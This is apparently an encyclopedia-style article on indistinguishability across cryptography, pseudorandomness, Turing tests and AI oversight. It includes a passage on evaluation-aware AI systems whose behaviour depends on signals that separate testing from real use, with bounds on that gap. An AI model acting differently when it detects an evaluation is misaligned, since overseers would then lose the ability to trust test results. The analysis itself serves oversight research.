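# Indistinguishability Relative to an Observer in Cryptography, Generative Adversarial Networks and AI Oversight

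## What does it mean for an observer to tell two things apart?

Two things are indistinguishable to an observer if the observer, given one of them, can do no better than guess which one it is. A shopper may be unable to tell a forged banknote from a real one, while a bank clerk with an ultraviolet lamp can. Cryptographers made this idea exact in the early 1980s, when they began to define a cipher as secure if no efficient computation can tell apart its outputs for two different messages. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and AI safety now use the same formal idea. AI safety researchers worry that people increasingly judge systems more capable than themselves. If a judge can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, the judge will approve both equally often.

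### The imitation game

These uses all derive from a parlour game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined an interrogator alone in a room who sends questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and reads their typewritten answers. The man tries to cause a wrong identification and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. This compares two error rates and sets no pass mark. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) trace the often-quoted figures, five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification, to a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

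Wigderson (2021), in *Imitation Games*, a public lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, showed how much computer scientists have gained by changing the referees and objects in Turing's imitation game. Let p₀ be the probability that a referee answers "human" when facing a human, and p₁ the probability of that answer when facing a machine. The machine succeeds if p₀ ≈ p₁ for every human referee. If the players are instead encryptions of two messages and the referees are efficient algorithms, the same condition defines secure encryption. If the players are truly random bits and the output of a generator, it defines pseudorandomness. If they are two databases that differ in one person's record, it defines differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Wigderson stressed that the limits on the referee are central in every version. Cryptographers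 noticed the similarity to Turing's game early. *How to Construct Random Functions*, a paper on functions that look random to any efficient computation, contains the remark "Notice the analogy with the Turing Test for intelligence."

### Sources, distinguishers and advantage

A source produces items at random with fixed probabilities. A die is a source, and so is a language model answering a given prompt. A sample is one such item. A distinguisher is an observer's test written as a procedure that takes a sample and outputs 0 or 1. The advantage of a distinguisher D on two sources A and B is the gap between its probabilities of outputting 1:

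Adv(D) = | Pr(D outputs 1 on A) − Pr(D outputs 1 on B) |

A procedure that ignores the sample, by always answering 1 or by tossing a coin, has advantage 0, and one that never errs has advantage 1. If a fair coin decides whether the sample comes from A or B, an observer with advantage a can name the source correctly with probability (1 + a)/2. Some researchers use half this scale. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, take the probability of a right answer minus one half.

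Because the formula takes an absolute value, an observer who is wrong more often than chance still tells the two things apart. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people talked for five minutes with a human and an AI system at once and then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. They were therefore right in only 27% of cases, but reversing all their verdicts would have made them right in 73%, an advantage of 0.46. GPT-4.5 fooled these people, but it was not indistinguishable from a human to them, because they separated the two rather well and only swapped the labels. LLaMa-3.1 came closer to indistinguishability, since they picked it as the human 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

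An observer class is the set of all distinguishers that observers of a given kind can run. Two sources are indistinguishable up to ε for a class if no distinguisher in it has an advantage above ε. Cryptographers usually take the class of efficient procedures and demand a negligible ε, and they call this condition computational indistinguishability. If the class contains every procedure whatever, the largest advantage on one sample is the total variation distance, which Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, gives in two equivalent forms:

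TV(A, B) = ½ · Σᵥ | Pr(A = v) − Pr(B = v) | = max over S of ( Pr(A ∈ S) − Pr(B ∈ S) )

The sum runs over all possible items v and the maximum over all sets S of items. The second form shows why no test can do better. A deterministic test is defined by the set S of items on which it outputs 1, and the best choice of S contains every item that A produces more often than B does. A test that tosses coins chooses randomly among deterministic tests, so on average it can do no better than the best of them.

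### An example with three bits

Suppose source A produces a uniformly random 3-bit string, so each of the eight strings has probability 1/8. Source B produces a uniformly random 3-bit string with an even number of ones, so 000, 011, 101 and 110 each have probability 1/4.

One observer sees only two of the bits, say the first two. Under A, the pair 01 comes from 010 or 011, with total probability 1/4. Under B, it comes only from 011, which also has probability 1/4. The same holds for any two positions and any pair of values, because in B any two bits determine the third. The observer therefore sees the same distribution under A and B, so every test on two bits has advantage 0.

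An observer who sees all three bits can count the ones and output 1 if the count is even. This test always outputs 1 on B and does so half the time on A, so its advantage is 1/2. No test can do better, because the total variation distance between A and B is also 1/2. The probabilities differ by 1/8 on each of the eight strings, so the differences add up to 1, and the distance is half of that sum.

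Suppose the second observer now gets k independent strings from the same source, and its test outputs 1 if all of them are even. The test still always outputs 1 on B but does so on A with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its advantage is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. That is 3/4 for two samples and above 0.999 for ten. No test does better. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (2024) notes that the largest advantage with k samples is the total variation distance between the two sources of k-sample batches, and here the best set S is the set of all-even batches. The observer who sees only two bits of each string gains nothing from more strings, however many, because every string is still missing a bit.

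The three-bit puzzle is too small for computing power to matter. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives a larger version, with 8-bit strings whose second, third and sixth bits always add up to an even number. Any two bits again look uniform. An observer who does not know which bits to add has 2⁸ = 256 subsets to consider, or 2ⁿ for strings of n bits. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, can find the right subset without trying them all. A designer can defeat this method by flipping each bit with some small probability, which is one possible way to make strings that take an unreasonable amount of computation to tell from random ones.

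### What an observer brings

The first of the five features that define an observer is computing power. Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, explained it with a coin toss. A player who calls heads or tails while the coin is in the air wins half the time, although the coin's motion already determines how it will land. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before the player can start a calculation. A powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed and momentum might raise the rate to 51%. Goldreich's version adds a player who has accurate measurements of the coin but cannot process them in time. That player also wins only half the time, which shows that having information is different from being able to use it.

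When two sources differ only slightly, an observer's ability to tell them apart depends on the number of samples. Suppose a loaded die shows a six one time in five instead of one in six. On a single throw the advantage is 1/30, too small for someone playing a board game to notice. Over 10,000 throws, a fair die should give about 1,667 sixes and the loaded one about 2,000, a gap of more than eight standard deviations.

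Access is the part of a thing that the observer gets to see. Someone on the telephone notices an accent that a reader of the same words in a letter would miss. Turing barred the interrogator from seeing, touching or hearing the players because their bodies have no bearing on whether a machine thinks. Access to a computer model can range from the outcomes of its decisions, to its predictions, to its answers to chosen queries, to its code.

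Private knowledge is whatever the observer knows that an imitator does not. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, people tried to impersonate a mutual friend in a text chat. The researchers set a topic for each round to keep out questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", any one of which would have exposed the impersonator. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose a language model's imitations of one person at least as often as that person's real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The groups were tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe the extreme case of an agent that asks for a password stored in all its copies. The agent exposes any imitator that has never met a copy, but an imitator that is allowed to question a copy beforehand learns the password and can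 then pass perfectly.

An observer who can ask questions may be able to tell apart things that otherwise look the same. Two students may hand in the same memorised answer, and a follow-up question shows which of them understood it. The definition of advantage still applies, with the whole conversation in place of the sample. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin ran the imitation game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Temtsin suggests that shorter limits may explain why models had passed in other experiments, but the result is hard to compare with Jones and Bergen's because Temtsin used the older GPT-4. More time helps an observer who knows what to ask, but *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses conversations from a later publication by Jones and Bergen, found that longer conversations were not reliably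 easier to classify.

These features do not rank observers on a single scale of strength. Hager and colleagues compared several judges on 557 pairs of conversations, each pair containing one human and one AI. The people who had held the conversations picked the human in 54.6% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which only read the transcripts, was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89.4%. These rates correspond to advantages of about 0.09, 0.56 and 0.79. (The machine judges are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on such text, which would count as private knowledge.) But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s that Opus 4.6 recognised every time. Against models with a persona prompt, Opus 4.6 dropped to 59% while GPTZero held steady. Calling one observer stronger than another makes sense only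 when the first can run every test that the second can, and often neither can run all of the other's tests.

### Behaviour is itself a distinguisher

So far an observer has been someone who wants to know which source is at work. The definitions also cover an agent with no such interest. Suppose that a person or a machine is in one of two situations, that its behaviour depends on the situation only through what it observes, and that the two situations are indistinguishable to it up to ε. Then the rate of any behaviour of that agent differs between the situations by at most ε. The proof takes two lines:

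1. Let D be the procedure "give the observation to the agent, and output 1 if the agent shows the behaviour".
2. The rates of the behaviour in the two situations are D's probabilities of outputting 1 on the two sources, so their difference is D's advantage, which is at most ε.

Cryptographers use the same argument and call it closure under efficient operations. If two sources are computationally indistinguishable, so are the results of running the same efficient algorithm on each (University of Toronto, *Lecture 4*). Mitropolsky (2026) concludes in *What is Intelligence?* that pseudorandom numbers can replace random ones in any later task, since a task that came out differently would be a way of telling them apart.

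The rule also applies to average losses. If each action carries a loss between 0 and B, the average loss in the two situations differs by at most B times the total variation distance between the observations. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) applies this to AI systems in testing and in real use, and bounds the gap by B·√(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and which situation it is in. Because of the square root, observations that carry only 0.01 nats of information still allow a gap of up to 14% of B. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with the test. This includes systems that react to peculiarities of a test without any strategy, and the proof above covers them too.

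The rule has three limits. First, ε has to cover every test the agent could run, including tests it cannot report. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked GPT-5 to tell human answers from its own and to explain each choice. It chose well, but its explanations only partly matched the features of the text that predicted its choices. Asking a system whether it can tell two situations apart may therefore underestimate ε. Second, the bound limits the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. With ε = 0.01, a behaviour that never occurs in one situation may still occur 1% of the time in the other, which is a high rate if the behaviour is dangerous. Third, a large ε does not show that the agent behaves differently in the two situations, because it may recognise which one it is in and still act the same in both.

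### Is indistinguishability always relative to the observer?

If A and B give every item the same probability, no observer can tell them apart. Their total variation distance is 0, so every test on samples has advantage 0, no matter how much computing power or how many samples it uses.

Zhao and colleagues base their account of the Turing test on this point. Interrogators may fail because human and machine answers follow the same distribution, in which case no observer could do better, or because the answers differ and the interrogators miss the difference. To find out which, they gave the same kind of material to different judges. Answers from humans and GPT-5 did differ, but the human judges mostly did not use the difference. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is chance, they scored 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to pick the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on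 both tasks, and a simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors and punctuation was right 92.5% of the time.

The one-time pad, a cipher that MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography* course gives as its example of perfect secrecy, is a true case of identical sources. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds a random key bit to it and sends 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message, no matter how many encrypted bits they see, provided that each bit has a fresh key.

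The recipient, who holds the key, can easily read the message. This is consistent with the mathematics because the recipient has a different sample, the encrypted bit together with the key. The two bits always match for the message 0 and always differ for the message 1, so the total variation distance between the recipient's two sources is 1. Similarly, anyone who watches a sample being made knows its source. A worker who sees a coin stamped knows which press made it, even if no laboratory could tell the two presses' coins apart. Whether an observer can tell identical sources apart therefore depends on what the observer has seen and knows, not on computing power.

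Samples alone cannot settle whether two sources are in fact identical, but a proof can, as it does for the one-time pad. For agents that respond to text, Mitropolsky and colleagues observe that there is no good way to test for identical behaviour, because there may be infinitely many contexts to try. Even simple sources can be hard to tell apart. The largest advantage with k samples is at most k times the total variation distance, so for two sources at a distance of one in a million, a thousand samples give an advantage of at most 0.001.

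## How does cryptography make different things look the same?

The one-time pad hides a message from every observer, but it uses up one key bit for every message bit, so two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in secret must first share a gigabyte of random key. Most everyday encryption uses a key of only a few hundred or a few thousand bits. With a key that short, the encryptions of different long messages don't all have the same distribution, and an observer with unlimited computing power could tell some of them apart. Cryptographers therefore accept schemes whose encryptions would take any real observer far too long to tell apart.

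### Security as a question of computing time

A public-key cipher lets anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared the public-key ciphers of their day to a handkerchief over the face. It hides a stranger's identity, but people still recognise their mother or a close friend behind it, and even a stranger's height and hair colour stay visible. Similarly, a cipher may be hard to undo for a random number but easy for an English sentence, or it may leak part of the message. A leak of each card's colour would ruin a game of poker over the telephone, which was one of the uses they had in mind.

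They therefore set a stronger requirement. Suppose a yes-or-no property of the message is easy to compute, and the more likely answer is right with probability p. Someone who has never seen the encrypted message can be right with probability p by always giving that answer. A system is ε-secure if, for every such property, an efficient observer who has seen the encrypted message can't be right with probability greater than p + ε. In the same year, Yao's *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (1982) proposed a new information theory that deals with "information that can be accessed through a feasible computation".

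The general definition that grew out of this work compares two families of sources, A₁, A₂, A₃, … and B₁, B₂, B₃, …, instead of two single sources. The index n is the security parameter, usually the length of the key. Cryptographers need a family because "efficient" has no clear meaning for one fixed size: a big enough table of answers handles any finite problem quickly. A procedure counts as efficient if some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³, limits its number of steps. The families are computationally indistinguishable if:

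for every efficient distinguisher D and every polynomial p, there is a size N such that for all n > N,

| Pr(D outputs 1 on Aₙ) − Pr(D outputs 1 on Bₙ) | < 1/p(n)

An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not, although it is only about 10⁻²¹ at n = 128. Cryptographers draw the line here because an observer with advantage 1/n¹⁰ could raise it close to 1 with roughly n²⁰ samples, which is still a polynomial number.

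The order of "for every" and "there is" matters in two ways. First, the sources come before the distinguisher, so the observer may know exactly how both sources work and choose a test to suit them. Only the sources' random choices, such as the key, are secret. Second, the size N comes after the distinguisher, so each test may have its own N. A family can satisfy the definition and still be easy to tell apart at n = 128, because the definition covers only what happens as n grows. Choosing an actual key length requires a concrete statement that no test taking at most t steps has an advantage above ε.

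### Stretching 128 bits into 256

The output of a pseudorandom generator can look the same as truly random strings even though the two sources are very different. For example, a generator that turns a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, one for each seed. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length, so the generator can produce at most one in every 2¹²⁸ of them, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸.

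An observer with unlimited time can run the generator on every seed, list the results, and output 1 if the sample is on the list. This test always outputs 1 on the generator's strings, but on a truly random string it outputs 1 with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, so the total variation distance between the two sources is close to its maximum of 1.

But a machine that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to finish the list. Even an observer that gives up after 2⁸⁰ seeds gains an advantage of only about 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 280 trillion, from this search. Levin similarly notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that the strings can't be random in the classical sense, but that the test that exposes them takes an unrealistic amount of time.

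Searching through the seeds is only one possible test. Cryptographers believe that no other fast test does noticeably better against a good generator, but they can't prove it. If P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, an observer could quickly find out whether some seed produces a given string, and no generator would be safe. A proof that pseudorandom generators exist would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers can prove some generators secure, but only under unproven assumptions. Levin credits Blum and Micali with the first such generator, which is secure if one particular function is one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to invert. He credits Yao with extending the result to any one-way function that only rearranges its inputs.

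People use such generators all the time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine-learning library JAX produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Generators also appear in theories of machine imitation, because a network trained to spot fakes is also an observer with limited computing power.

### The encryption game

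Cryptographers now usually define secure encryption through a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger makes a public key and a secret key, and publishes the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin, encrypts one message or the other accordingly, and hands over the result.
4. The adversary names the message.

The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary correctly guesses which of the two messages was encrypted with probability at most negligibly above 1/2. A scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same output is insecure, because the adversary can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given. Encryption therefore has to be random, with many possible outputs for each message.

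Goldwasser and Micali built such a scheme from squares. The owner picks two large primes, publishes their product N, and keeps the primes secret. The owner also publishes a number y that no square leaves as a remainder when divided by N, chosen so that a standard quick test can't show this. To send the bit 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with N, divides the square by N, and sends the remainder. To send the bit 1, the sender multiplies the square by y before dividing.

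With the toy values N = 21 = 3 × 7 and y = 5, the squares leave remainders 1, 4 and 16 when divided by 21, so these are the possible encryptions of 0. Multiplying them by 5 and taking remainders again gives 5, 20 and 17, the possible encryptions of 1. Someone who knows the prime factor 3 can tell the two sets apart by dividing by 3, because 1, 4 and 16 leave remainder 1, while 5, 20 and 17 leave remainder 2. For larger primes the calculation is slightly longer but still fast. Everyone else sees the same numbers without knowing the factors, and for an N with hundreds of digits, nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to tell the two sets apart without them.

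Unlike in the one-time pad, where the encryptions of 0 and 1 have exactly the same distribution, the two sets of encryptions here don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. An observer with enough time could factor N and read everything. The key holder has no more computing power than anyone else, but has private information that makes the calculation short.

The scheme's security rests on the assumption that squares are hard to recognise in this setting, and Goldwasser and Micali showed that even a slight ability to recognise them would break the scheme. A procedure that is right for 51% of the numbers in question must answer "square" at least two percentage points more often on squares than on non-squares. To test a particular number q, someone with such a procedure can multiply q by each of 40,000 random squares. The products are random squares if q is a square, and random non-squares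 otherwise. They then run the procedure on all the products and compare the number of "square" answers with the number it gives for 40,000 known squares. This identifies q correctly more than 99% of the time. So for a given N, if an efficient procedure does slightly better than guessing, there is also an efficient one that is almost always right.

*The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) described three very different definitions of security, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Yao. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gave a short proof that Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions are equivalent. One requires that encryptions of different messages look alike, and the other that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its content. The main idea in one direction is that if an observer could learn some property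 of a message from its encryption, an adversary could choose two messages that differ in that property and tell their encryptions apart. The original proof covered only equally likely messages, but *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) extended it to any distribution.

The result also depends on the adversary's access. In a stricter version of the game, an adversary with the same computing power may also ask the challenger to decrypt anything except the encrypted message at issue. The scheme with squares then fails. If the challenge is 5, the adversary can multiply it by the square 4 and ask for the decryption of 20, a different number that encrypts the same bit.

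### From one sample to many

The definition gives the observer a single sample, while real observers see many. The hybrid argument shows that the extra samples usually make little difference. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε on one sample, then none has an advantage above kε on k independent samples, provided that the observer can produce fresh samples from both sources.

To prove it, take any test D on batches of k samples. Let Hᵢ be a batch of i samples from B followed by k − i samples from A, so that H₀ is all A and Hₖ is all B. Let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. Now build a test D′ for a single unknown sample:

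1. Pick a position j from 1 to k at random.
2. Produce j − 1 samples of B and k − j samples of A.
3. Put the unknown sample in position j, between the two groups, and run D on the batch.

The batch is Hⱼ₋₁ if the unknown sample comes from A and Hⱼ if it comes from B. D′ therefore outputs 1 with probability (p₀ + … + pₖ₋₁)/k on A and (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k on B. The difference is (pₖ − p₀)/k because the other terms cancel, so the advantage of D′ is the advantage of D divided by k. Since the advantage of D′ is at most ε, the advantage of D is at most kε.

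For example, if the best advantage on one sample is 2⁻⁶⁰, then about a million samples (2²⁰) raise it to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion. The earlier rule for total variation distance had the same form but applied to all observers. Here D′ needs a slightly larger budget than D, because it has to run D and also produce k − 1 samples.

The proof needs the condition about fresh samples. Suppose source A picks one random 128-bit string at the start, keeps it secret, and outputs it every time, while source B outputs a new random string every time. An observer can't tell the sources apart from one sample, since either way it is a random string. Two samples are enough to tell them apart almost perfectly, because A repeats itself and B practically never does. The proof fails at step 2 because an observer who holds one unknown sample can't make another sample of A without knowing the secret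 string. This is also why nobody should use a one-time pad key twice.

Goldwasser and Micali used an early form of the argument to get from single bits to whole messages. If a test distinguishes encryptions of 0000 from encryptions of 1111, it must also distinguish encryptions of some two neighbours in the chain 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111. Neighbours differ in one bit, so the test can be used to distinguish an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with at least a quarter of the original advantage. By a similar chain, if a test distinguishes a generator's 256-bit strings from random ones with advantage a, then at some position an efficient predictor can guess the next bit from the earlier ones with probability at least 1/2 + a/256. Finzi and colleagues credit Yao with the result that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when nobody can efficiently predict its next bit.

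### How much structure can an observer find?

Indistinguishability gives a yes-or-no answer for a pair of sources. In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of a single source looks random, and how much looks structured, to an observer with a given computing budget. They start from data compression. To describe a piece of data briefly, one can first write down a program P that gives each possible string a probability, and then encode the actual data using those probabilities. A string x then takes about log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so likely strings get short codes. Let P\* be the program that makes the total as short as possible on average, among programs that run within a time limit T:

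P\* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over the data X. The total has two parts, and each gets a name:

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P\*|, the structure that the observer can find and use;
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], what still looks random to the observer.

A long run of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity but high entropy, because the best program for it is very short ("all strings are equally likely"). A source that produces either 010101… or 101010… has little of either.

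Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output with the generator's program and the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. Finzi and colleagues proved that for every polynomial-time observer, n bits of output from such a generator have a time-bounded entropy above n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the largest advantage any such observer has in distinguishing the output from random bits. So these observers see nearly all of the million bits as noise.

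More computing power never makes the shortest total description longer, but it can reduce the part that counts as structure. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, producing shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited power can simulate the rules and doesn't need to know about the shapes. An observer with less power does better by learning what kinds of shapes there are and how they behave, and may end up with a longer program than the rules that produced the data.

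Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities with neural networks. Suppose a network reads a million words, and its average prediction error falls steadily from 10 bits per word to 4 over the first 200,000 words, then stays at 4. The area between the error curve and its final level, ½ × 6 × 200,000 = 600,000 bits, is a rough estimate of the structure the network has absorbed. The remaining 4 bits per word, or 4 million bits for another million words, count as randomness. The curve would stay flat on the output of a good pseudorandom generator, so the area would be about zero. Finzi and colleagues also tried a more rigorous method, which measures how far a student network's predictions are from those of the teacher network that generates its training data. The area method usually gave higher values, but the two methods' estimates correlated well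 across four groups of datasets.

In one experiment, researchers changed only the order in which a network had to predict the parts of the same data. In Shannon's information theory, the order makes no difference to the total amount of information. Yet some orders led to both a higher final error and more estimated structure, and networks trained on those orders did better on tasks unlike those they had trained on. This fits the idea of a one-way function, where prediction is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Predicting in the harder direction can force a network to learn more.

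The estimates depend on what neural networks manage to learn in practice. If a curve is flat, these networks found no structure, but another fast program still might. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues proved only that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, whereas the estimates for some natural data grow much faster. A high epiplexity also doesn't show whether the structure will be useful for a particular task.

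### When the limits on observers turn out to be wrong

Every claim in this section about what limited computing power cannot do is a conjecture, apart from simple counting arguments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern method, which is to define a game and then show that any efficient adversary who wins it could also solve a well-studied problem. This is much better than trusting a cipher until someone breaks it, but security still depends on the well-studied problem being hard, and someone may find a faster way to solve it.

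HAWK is an experimental system for digital signatures, which people use to check that a message is authentic. A team including researchers from Leiden University and the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, and the model found one that helped. The expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, the small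 version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the system on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

If a signature scheme is broken, someone without the owner's key can forge signatures that pass the check. This is a different failure from telling two sources apart, so the attack on HAWK doesn't refute any claim of indistinguishability. It also doesn't affect other lattice-based systems. The computation the attack needs still grows exponentially with HAWK's key length, and larger keys remain impractical to break. HAWK is therefore as secure as before if the only test is whether a polynomial-time attack exists. But the attack lowered the estimate of how much computation it takes to break a key of a given length, which ended HAWK's candidacy because doubling the key size would have cancelled most of its appeal.

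The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The improved attack works against 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. It still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which are impossible to obtain in practice, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

The other result concerns two of the best-known problems in algorithms. 3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and many researchers hypothesized that nobody ever would. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take on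 the order of n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which the two researchers simplified and extended. The new algorithms bring no practical gain for now, because even without their enormous constant factors, n would have to exceed 10³⁷⁶ before the new exponent halved the time for 3SUM.

Many other hypotheses were refuted at the same time. Researchers had shown that a faster algorithm for one of these problems would give a faster algorithm for another, and they took these links as evidence that all the problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that each link is also an algorithm, so one breakthrough speeds up the whole group. Cryptographic proofs use the same kind of link, and a fast solution to the underlying problem would break every scheme whose security depends on it. Some hypotheses were not refuted, including those about versions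 of 3SUM with four or more numbers and about the satisfiability of logical formulas.

The algorithm does not affect pseudorandom generators. A computation with n² steps was already efficient under the definition, so reducing it to n^1.9992 steps doesn't let efficient observers do anything new. The result does matter for fine-grained cryptography, which aims to protect secrets from observers whose computing power exceeds the honest users' only by a polynomial factor. *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* (2020) describes one-way functions and public-key schemes of this type. Their security depends on the average-case hardness of Zero-k-Clique, the problem of finding k points in a network whose connecting links have weights that sum to zero. Claude found the algorithm when it was supposed to be checking and improving such constructions. The strongest form of the assumption,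 that random instances take about nᵏ steps, is now known to be false, though a version with a slightly smaller exponent could still hold.

Even if every version of that assumption failed, one-way functions could still exist. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) cites a result by Alman, Huang and Yeo that if one-way functions don't exist, then hardness assumptions about random Zero-k-Clique instances with a hidden solution are false for large enough k. Such hardness would therefore prove that one-way functions exist, but they may exist without it.

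## Can a simple imitation pass every test in a class?

A pseudorandom generator imitates a source that is easy to describe, a series of fair coin tosses. Many other sources are hard to describe. Whether a cancer patient survives for five years, for example, depends on more than anyone can write down. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that a convincing imitation only has to be somewhat more complicated than the tests it must pass, however complicated the source is.

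### The regularity lemma

The theorem is about items that carry a yes-or-no label. An item x might be a patient's file, written as a string of n bits, with the label 1 if the patient was alive five years later and 0 if not. Let g(x) be the probability that item x has label 1. The function g can be anything, even one far too hard for any computer to work out, and its values may all be 0 or 1. A simulator is a function p used to label items at random, giving each item x the label 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. A test receives one item with one label, which comes from either g or p, and outputs 0 or 1. The item is always real, so the simulator only has to imitate the labels.

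The size of a test or a simulator is the number of elementary logical operations in its computation. Computer scientists now call the theorem the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma:

for every g, every size s and every ε > 0, there is a simulator p of size O(s/ε²) such that no test of size up to s has an advantage above ε.

Here O(s/ε²) means at most a fixed multiple of s/ε². The bound doesn't depend on the function g, so a harder target doesn't require a larger simulator.

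The name comes from Szemerédi's regularity lemma of 1975, a result in graph theory about large networks with many links, such as a map of who knows whom in a city. It shows that the people can be split into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look randomly placed. Trevisan and colleagues proved that a weaker version of that lemma is a special case of their own. In that case, the items are pairs of people, the label is whether they know each other, and each test checks whether one person belongs to some set S and the other to some set T.

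### Building the simulator one correction at a time

One of the two proofs by Trevisan and colleagues constructs the simulator directly. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned a version of it into an explicit algorithm. With a fixed step of ε in place of their variable one, it runs as follows:

1. Start with the guess p(x) = 1/2 for every item.
2. Look for a test A in the class that tells the labels from g and p apart with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
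3. Suppose A outputs 1 more often on the real labels (if not, swap its outputs). Raise p(x) by ε wherever A outputs 1 only for the label 1, and lower it by ε wherever A outputs 1 only for the label 0. Keep every guess between 0 and 1.
4. Go back to step 2.

For example, suppose that half the patients are under 60 and 80% of them survive, while only 30% of the older patients do. Let ε be 0.1, and take the test that outputs 1 if a younger patient survived or an older patient died. On real labels it outputs 1 with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.75. On labels from the starting guess the probability is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.25. The first correction changes the guesses to 0.6 for younger patients and 0.4 for older ones, which reduces the advantage to 0.15. The second changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, which reduces it to 0.05. No other test that uses only age and survival now has a larger advantage,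 so if the class has only such tests, the procedure stops. The guess for younger patients is still 0.1 too low, which is an error the tolerance ε allows.

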